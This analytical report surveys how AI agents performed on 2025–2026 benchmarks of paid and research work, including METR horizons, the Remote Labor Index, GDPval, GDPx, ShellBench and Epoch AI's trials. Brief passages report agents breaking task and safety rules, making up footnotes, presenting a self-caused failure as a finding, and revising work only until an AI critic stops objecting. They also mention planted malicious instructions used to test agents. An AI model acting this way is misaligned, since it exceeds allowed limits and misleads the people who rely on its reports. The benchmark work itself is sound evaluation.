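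The curves differ most when high reliability is required. METR's curve gives Mythos Preview a 99% horizon, the length of task it would complete 99 times in 100, of about 4 minutes, while assuming a constant risk of failure gives 14 minutes. Ord notes that the Weibull distribution puts the 99% horizon at only a twentieth of what METR's type of curve predicts, and that the data don't show which is right. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, so nobody knows the 99% horizon.

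### Does longer mean harder?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the measure rests on a flawed premise, and objects to using human time to measure difficulty. He describes a METR task that requires writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Some of that time must have been spent working through one rule after another, which is tedious for a person but may not be especially hard for a model.

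On METR's tasks, the time a human needs is a good guide to how often AI models succeed. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all their models, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks. The relationship may not hold for other work. In the Remote Labor Index, for instance, agents' success on freelance projects does not fall as projects get longer.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether something besides length makes tasks hard. They scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the solver's resources or has a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. In a sample of failed attempts, the researchers noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out the information they needed.

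However, models improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is METR's best reply to the criticism that its trend comes from artificial tasks. If messiness lowers success rates without slowing progress, agents will get to messy tasks later but at the same pace. The reply is weakened by the fact that even the messiest tasks in the suite have answers that a program can mark. The researchers acknowledge that progress might be meaningfully slower on real software engineering work.

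The suite is narrow in other ways. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites the researchers' own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: none involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all the tasks in the original suite were software engineering or research, and Kwa and colleagues found evidence that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields. A horizon of a working week in software is therefore no reason to expect that an agent can manage a week of event planning.

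Witkin also complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But METR's own evidence shows that outsiders are much slower than people who already do the job. On a small set of issues in METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

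If the same factor applied across the suite, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours of an experienced employee's time, and a horizon of a working week to between two hours and a day. METR reasonably replies that an agent, like a contractor, starts a task without background knowledge of the project, so contractors are the right people to time. Its researchers are also more confident in the trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves all the models' results in the same direction. Neither point helps an employer who wants to know whether an agent can take over a task from somebody who has maintained the same code for years.

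OpenAI's internal figures give some idea of how agents do on that kind of work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve to the October figures, with three and six hours as the midpoints of the bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes. This rough estimate from two points is about a seventeenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The difference between contractors and experienced staff could explain nearly all of this gap, even if the messiness of the tasks had no effect.

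In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam thinks the discrepancy is much more damaging. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. These are 41 and 33 times shorter than METR-style estimates for current models. But METR hadn't measured those models when the estimates appeared, so the estimates were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, and the extrapolation may explain part of the gap. Naam is still right that nobody should read METR's chart as a forecast of what an agent will finish unaided in an office.

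In OpenAI's figures, the agents' success rate also varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Task length may explain some of this variation, since monitoring a training run could be quicker than writing the code. But the gap between the best and worst kinds of work was 54 percentage points, while the success rate was only 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones.

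## Complete office and freelance projects

METR's tasks come from software and research, where longer tasks are usually harder. Much other paid computer work is done for a client who wants something specific, such as an advert or a set of drawings, and who either uses the result or sends it back. Five recent tests give agents jobs of this kind, and the top score ranges from 12% on one test to 74% on another. Much of that spread is probably due to how much the agent has to find out for itself and whether it has to produce a document or a piece of visual or audio work.

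### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 freelance projects published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, paying an average of $41 for each piece of past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work that the freelancer delivered. By the freelancers' account, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Much of the set is video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture.

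The researchers left out work that has to be done on site, needs a team, or involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring. They also left out jobs whose results take time to show, such as raising a website's search ranking, and anything that evaluators couldn't open in a web browser. They excluded most legal work for privacy reasons. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have learned little from including them.

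These exclusions affect the score in both directions. Agents would do better if the writing jobs were left in, but an agent that scored 100% would still be untested on projects that depend on talking to people. The standard prompt in 2025 told agents not to ask questions, though good freelancers often start by asking some.

Three evaluators compare each piece of the agent's work with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues had found that detailed rubrics often weren't enough, because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

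The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of it would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They reviewed every pass, and two of them went through a random 50 comparisons without finding any work that had been failed unfairly. Unlike METR's maintainers, the evaluators knew which version was the human's. That may have led them to fail agents in some close cases, though there can't have been many of those in 2025.

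### From six projects to 51

At the launch, the best agent was Manus, a general-purpose agent from the company Butterfly Effect. It passed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.75% and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 4.17%. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the last figure as 16.1%, as first published.)

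On 22 October 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% (51 of 240 projects), GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83% (50) and Fable 5.1 third with 17.92% (43). The sampling error on such a score is about five percentage points either way, so Opus 5.5's lead of one project is too small to show that it is better than GPT-6 Astra. The rise from six projects to 51 in a year is far too large to be chance.

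The agents also got much more time, money and software over that year. In 2025 a session ended after an hour by default, an agent could spend at most $30 on a project, and the average piece of work cost $2.34 to produce. Few of the programs the projects required were installed, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By July 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip if the job needed one. It could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent checked the work against the brief, and the first revised it until it passed or the money ran out.

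The Center for AI Safety didn't report how a 2025 model would do under the new conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better conditions. But GPT-5.5's result gives a rough limit on what the conditions could have done alone. It is a much stronger model than any tested at the launch, and it passed only 15 projects in the new setup. If a 2025 model would have passed no more than that, better conditions alone explain at most nine of the 45 extra passes. Opus 4.5's score also suggests that the conditions had a limited effect, since it scored 3.75% after the testers had already lengthened the time limit and installed more software. A strong model may benefit more from 24 hours and a critic than a weak one, so some of the remaining rise probably required both a better model and better conditions.

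Better conditions also make failed attempts more expensive. If an attempt used up Fable 5's whole $150, trying the agent first on a $200 project would save money only if it succeeded more than 75% of the time, even if checking the result cost nothing.

### How the work falls short

One client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is roughly rectangular, and wanted to see the same ring with a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The client provided a photo and a table of specifications, and asked for a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than anything from earlier models, but on a closer look the prongs that hold the stone were crude, rounded shapes, which the Center for AI Safety called unprofessional. The Center showed three of Fable 5's projects in its July article and thought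 a client would have rejected all three.

The 2025 agents failed in cruder ways. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations. Of the agents' work, 45.6% was poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% had parts that didn't match one another. A single piece of work could have several faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. The researchers attributed many of the failures to agents being unable to check their own work, particularly where checking meant watching, listening or playing.

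The few projects that agents completed successfully in 2025 mostly involved sound or images that a single tool can generate or edit, such as effects for a retro video game, a vocal track separated from its backing, or a Halloween advert with a coupon code. Agents also did well at report writing, data collection and interactive charts, which consist entirely of text and code.

The length of the freelance projects had surprisingly little effect on the models' success. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by the hours that people had needed, pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. On METR's tasks, by contrast, an agent's odds of success on a 30-hour task are about a seventh of its odds on a 3-hour one, using the slope that fits Claude Mythos Preview. Even Fable 5 had only 38 passes across all the groups, and the freelancers reported their own hours, so the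 data could miss a small decline, but a drop as steep as METR's should still be visible.

The time a job takes a person is probably not a consistent measure of how hard it is for a model across different trades. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or playtest a fast game, but models still can't do either. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. Across all freelance work, whether a model can do a job depends more on the kind of job than on its length.

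### Why the judges are still people

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. It was an agent that opened both versions of a project, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its pass threshold on four earlier models until it passed about as much of their work as people did, which was 3.3%. Then they tried it on two newer models:

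| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. It did put the models in nearly the right order.

In one project that went wrong, the client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in a design program, turn it around and compare it with the picture. Human evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each project in 2025. Operating graphical software is one of the things agents do worst, so an agent that can't build the model properly is also likely to miss the flaws in another agent's model.

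The threshold was another weakness, because the researchers had set it using work whose faults were mostly obvious. The critic may have made things worse, because an agent that revises its work until another AI finds no more faults will tend to remove the faults an AI can detect and leave the ones an automated judge would miss. The Center for AI Safety didn't test this, but the same problem would apply to any company that has one agent approve another's work.

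AI judges are still useful for ranking models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Opus 5.5 first, with 1,866 points, on a version of OpenAI's GDPval tasks. In the edition that Brand and Burnham describe, Gemini 3 Pro compared each model's work only with other models' work, so the rating doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 matches a human professional.

### Expert projects that a program can mark

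Agents' Last Exam mostly avoids the problem by including only work with a checkable result. Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors, said the team wanted to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027 (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). More than 250 professionals contributed, mostly by submitting projects they had already finished. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and about a tenth of the tasks are public (Sun, Han and colleagues, *Agents' Last Exam*, 2026).

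Because a program must be able to check the results, the researchers would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", which gives it nothing to compare the result with. They would accept a request to rebuild an existing game, since a program can check the maps and characters against the original. Many tasks also have a condition that the work must meet to earn any marks. For example, an agent planning the path of a cutting tool gets zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurately it would have shaped the part.

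The public tasks come in three overlapping tiers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best overall result, with a full pass on 24.0% of the tasks:

| Tier | Tasks | Full pass | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the Last-Exam tier, but that tier is made up of the tasks on which most agents had scored zero. The Full-Spectrum tier, which has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, is a fairer sample of professional computer work.

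As of 23 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, fully passing 45.9% of 122 tasks with a mean score of 77.4%. The tasks differ from June's, so the near-doubling is only a loose guide to progress. Two OpenAI models on the new list can be compared more closely because both ran in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the tasks, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 42.6%. The list didn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

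Sun and colleagues also examined why one agent, Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, failed. In about three quarters of its failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. The researchers conclude that the agent mainly lacked specialist knowledge, which led it to write a makeshift script where a professional would open the proper program. About a third of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, but most agents rarely used one. Agents might also avoid these programs because they operate them badly, as the freelance projects suggest, even when they know which one to use. More training on the subject would help if the agents lack knowledge, but if they struggle to operate the programs, they need better computer use.

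### What GDPval puts in the prompt

On GDPval, agents have already caught up with professionals. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, and experts compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the humans when GDPval launched in September 2025. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of the comparisons and tying 14%, so the experts preferred the human's work about a quarter of the time.

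People do much of the work when they write the prompts. In an auditing task from Patwardhan and colleagues, the agent has to choose which rows of a bank's quarterly figures to test. The prompt lists the units that have caused trouble before, such as trade finance in Brazil. It also gives the two metrics that carry extra risk, the size of change between quarters that deserves attention, and even the column in which to mark the chosen rows. A junior auditor would have to get most of this from last year's files or from a colleague, and that is arguably the harder part of the job.

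Transformer found the same pattern across occupations. Models did well when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, and less well in jobs that depend on relationships or working out what a client really wants.

This can't fully explain the difference between the tests, because the Remote Labor Index also supplies everything the worker needs. The tests differ mainly in the product. A GDPval answer is usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which a language model can write directly. A freelance project more often ends in an object, a film or a piece of music, which the agent has to make with other programs and then judge by eye or ear.

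APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, gives a better idea of how missing context affects agents. Its 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take experts about two hours each, compared with seven for GDPval's, but the agent works in a file system full of material about other clients and projects. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, 30%, which is far below GDPval scores despite the shorter tasks. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Mercor's experts revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and an AI marks the answers against a rubric.

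### Two thousand files and a snack company

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released GDPx on 2 November 2026 as a successor to GDPval in which agents must search for the information they need. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Agents have eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task, compared with $16.29 for Carbon. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance.

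The 12% is an average of pass-or-fail marks and graded scores over three attempts, although press reports have treated it as the share of tasks completed. GDPx covers 11 equally weighted fields, and menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that the type of marking depends on the field.

It may also understate what the models can do. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and that Astra would come first without those three fields. The 14 start-ups that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have something to gain from tasks that today's models fail. None of the three press accounts gives a human score, so it is hard to say how many of the tasks a good associate would finish in eight hours.

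The zeros in law and finance on GDPx depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On Snorkel AI's own legal benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon passes 46% of the tasks. Snorkel AI also lists a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, on which Astra passes 15.8% in Codex and half that in ChatGPT. Agents can do some legal work, but they have trouble with a complete matter spread over thousands of files, much as they do on AA-Briefcase.

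### Everyday chores

ShellBench, which appeared on 24 November 2026, tests agents on everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses, booking a venue and answering a long email thread. The OpenClaw Foundation built it with researchers from Hugging Face, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, and modelled its 100 tasks on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. Each task comes with a messy collection of emails, receipts and out-of-date records, and a few contain planted malicious instructions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%.

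ShellBench counts only full passes, and the most common failure (51%) was finding the right information but leaving part of the job undone. In a dinner-party task, the agents chose the correct restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 of those attempts met all the requirements. Most often, the agent left out the files that supported its budget and timing. The scoring doesn't distinguish between a host who only cares that the table is booked and an accounts department that cares a great deal about the files.

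Other failures would bother anyone. Agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments in 40.3% of attempts at one task, and in another they failed to account properly for a child's school pickup 79.5% of the time. These rates cover all 12 models, so the best ones may do better. About one in ten of the attempts that got every fact and deliverable right still broke a safety requirement. GDPx tested models in a harder setting, cybersecurity, where they broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 attempts, according to Tamindir.

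The results also varied from run to run, as they did on AA-AnalystAgent. When Astra attempted each task three times, it succeeded every time on 48.8% of the tasks and at least once on 75.1%. It therefore failed all three attempts on about a quarter of the tasks and succeeded only sometimes on about another quarter.

ShellBench's full paper wasn't out yet in late November. The benchmark also didn't cover the companies' own consumer apps, where the models may do better or worse. Faisal reports no human score. Most adults could book the restaurant and attach the files, but a busy, tired parent might sometimes forget the school pickup too.

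### The five tests side by side

| Test | Human standard | First best score | Later best score | Where agents fail most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | The freelancer's own work, with people as judges | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.25% (October 2026) | Poor quality and incomplete work (2025 agents) |
| GDPval | An expert's work on the same task, compared blind | Close to parity (September 2025) | 74% wins and ties (February 2026) | Jobs that depend on relationships or unstated wishes |
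| Agents' Last Exam | Professionals' reference results, mostly checked by a program | 24.0% full pass (June 2026) | 45.9% full pass, on a different set of tasks (November 2026) | Misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach |
| GDPx | Tasks from specialist firms, no human score reported | 12% (November 2026) | No later score | Law and finance |
| ShellBench | Fixed criteria, no human score reported | 62.5% (November 2026) | No later score | Leaving part of the job undone |

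## Work that calls for judgment about what to do

In all five of those tests, someone else has already written the brief. For example, the client has decided that the ring should have a marquise-cut stone, and the worker only has to make it. Many people earn much of their pay by deciding what is worth making and, later, whether the result is good enough.

An open-ended task is one whose goal, method or standard of success is not fully stated in advance. A missing method matters least, because a clear standard will still show whether the worker's approach succeeded. A mathematician may need years to prove a stated theorem, and nobody can tell her how to do it, but the task is closed for practical purposes because the goal is fixed and her colleagues can check every line of the proof. Choosing which question to work on for the next month is open-ended, because even when the month is over she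 won't know how the other questions would have gone.

A task can also be long without being open. Typing up a parish's burial registers might take a year, but anyone with the registers can check the typing. Deciding which of three charts should come first in a report takes five minutes, and two good editors may disagree about it. As a rough test, a task is open if nobody could write down, before the work starts, a check that would settle whether it had succeeded.

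A careful prompt can specify decisions that a task would otherwise leave to the agent. GDPval's auditing prompt, for example, included much of what an auditor would normally have to work out. A fair test of judgment has to leave some of those decisions to the agent, and someone then has to grade the work without an answer key. In 2026 Epoch AI tried this with its own staff's work, and a team led from Princeton University did so with unpublished research.

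### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

For its Automation Reports, published in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the work by hand, using the criteria it applies to its own staff.

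Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. The scores include partial credit, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. They write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the 65% may have come from the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

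One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A researcher would probably suspect the budget, raise it and start again. Astra instead treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic check might well have passed the work despite this misinterpretation, since the experiment ran and produced numbers.

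In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but it crammed so much into its graphic that the point got lost. Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple chart. Much of the skill in that job is knowing what to leave out, and examples don't show what was left out.

Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the set of tasks because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Staff have partly automated that step in their daily work. Removing the task makes the models look slightly worse than they are. If it had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, a simple average would have been about 68%.

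Newer models have not changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) covers six more models, including the two in its title, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

These are only a few tasks from one small organisation. The conditions were also harsher than in a first week at work, when a new designer can ask whether a graphic is for a report or a social media post. A person with one attempt and nobody to ask would probably miss some of the criteria too.

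An earlier test suggests that feedback may help less than one would hope. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over three of his tasks in February 2026. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article about how well people had forecast AI progress, and supplied the data. The draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey's questions and explained the forecasters' errors with claims that the data did not support. Ho gave two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all. Some problems were fixed but new ones appeared, and he decided that he would rather start from scratch.

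The other two tasks needed less judgment, and agents failed at those too. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than 10,000 subscribers.

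Copying footnotes takes almost no judgment, so a lack of judgment can't explain all of these failures. Ho still expected agents to manage the article last, though he himself finds writing it easier than rebuilding the interface. He gave agents an even chance of rebuilding the interface by around late 2027, of publishing an article by mid-2028 and of writing one he really liked by late 2028 or early 2029.

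Ho also did not expect to lose his job once agents could do all three. He points out that if Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People tend to discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them.

### Two unpublished papers

A research project involves many more open choices than a newsletter article. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

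Kirgis and colleagues use the term "shadow evaluation" for a test in which an agent works on questions whose findings it cannot look up, and the people who spent months on each question can judge its attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness, had six days for each question, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 for model calls, further money for computing, and full use of a computer and the open web.

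The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The researchers had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of the 11 who answered expected that they would.

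The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents mostly went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued in its paper that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called that inference "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

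The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it mixed the fatal ones with many small ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. A doctoral student whose supervisor has rejected ten drafts will usually start to doubt the idea itself. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

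Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. Sol found a real-world dataset to work with, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It had little money left when it began to test a promising one at scale, and its paper had the same basic faults as before.

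This is a small study. Its graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will come soon. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had made no progress. The original researchers had months, while the agents had six days, although the unspent money suggests that a lack of resources wasn't what held Opus 4.8 back.

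The study gives little idea of how often agents would fail on other questions, or how Anthropic's strongest model of the time would have done. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. But agents made the same kind of mistake in both projects and with both models, so the mistakes probably weren't just bad luck.

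The researchers disagree about whether the mistake shows a lack of creativity or an agent locked into its first conclusions. The answer affects how long the gap lasts, because agents that lack creativity may need a better model, while a harness could help agents that get locked in by regularly handing the question to a fresh agent that knows nothing about the abandoned attempts. Opus 4.8 could have started fresh agents itself, and did so for other purposes, but it rarely used them to start over.

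### What AI companies report about their own research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Limiting the definition to well-defined tasks under human direction excludes most of what Kirgis and colleagues tested, and a system could meet it without ever choosing a research question. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

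People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, assess the results and decide what to release. The company sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings, using a framework from Epoch AI that divides AI research into more than 60 tasks. Agents did more in every phase between January and August, but they still rarely did high-level planning. This could be because agents plan badly, or because researchers enjoy planning and keep it for themselves.

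*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, covers a later OpenAI update in which staff said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, staff worked out some solutions with Codex, and one researcher said the agent had suggested important ideas.

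Staff also thought they were still better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed but was not at all sure the advantage would last.

OpenAI measured and reported all of this itself. Because it sells these agents, its admission that people still have most of the ideas is somewhat more believable than a high success rate would be. But OpenAI also has a reason to assure the public that people remain in charge, and researchers may overrate their own taste. Another weakness of the overall success rates, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the models as the models improved.

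Anthropic also relies on its own measurements. Kirgis and colleagues note that, in arguing for AI-driven progress, it cites Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions, as judged by a language model. The user normally sets the goal in these sessions, even if nobody has written the tests. AI judges can also overrate work, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects.

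### Signs that the gap is smaller

The best examples of agents choosing what to do come from individual trials. Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and told it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning before the projects went out to bid. Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the service's first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan.

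Fable exercised some judgment here, because Mollick had left almost everything open except the income and his own time. It is harder to say whether the judgment was good. That depends mainly on whether salespeople pay for the service, which could take a year to find out. Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he still finds important areas where it falls well behind people.

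Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to the launch claims that Mowshowitz relays in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The solutions are impressive if they hold up, but physicists had already posed the problems. People had also already posed the questions in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research mathematics that Epoch AI expanded in July 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. Solving any of them would show great ability at hard, closed work, but it would be little evidence that the model could have chosen the question.

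Skill at solving well-defined problems can make up for poor judgment about which ones to attempt. A mathematician with 50 possible questions and time for one has to choose well. If an agent can attempt all 50 for a few hundred dollars, and a program can check the proofs, a bad choice does little harm. People would still have to decide which results mattered, but they could do it after seeing the answers. Trying every option won't help with a drug trial or a new shop, where each attempt takes months and costs a lot of money.

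AI systems have also had whole research papers accepted. Kirgis and colleagues report that AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That year another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at ACL, a major conference on language processing, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Acceptance is a noisy standard. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had run the process again, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. Generating a paper is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and mention only the successes. The original authors in the shadow evaluation had their own biases, but they had studied the question for months and could hardly have missed what was wrong with the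 answer.

### How much depends on automatic checking

A common explanation for this pattern is that AI agents improve fastest where a program can check their answers. Much of their training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. A program can score millions of attempts at fixing a bug, but no program can check whether a question was worth a month of work. A person can give an opinion on that, but getting it is slow and expensive.

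Much of the evidence suggests that agents are weaker at work that calls for judgment about what to do. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat expert humans at AI research, such as finding faster ways to train a small language model, or using a weaker model to help train a stronger one. In each experiment, the agent had a number to improve. The best models in Epoch AI's tests also did better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

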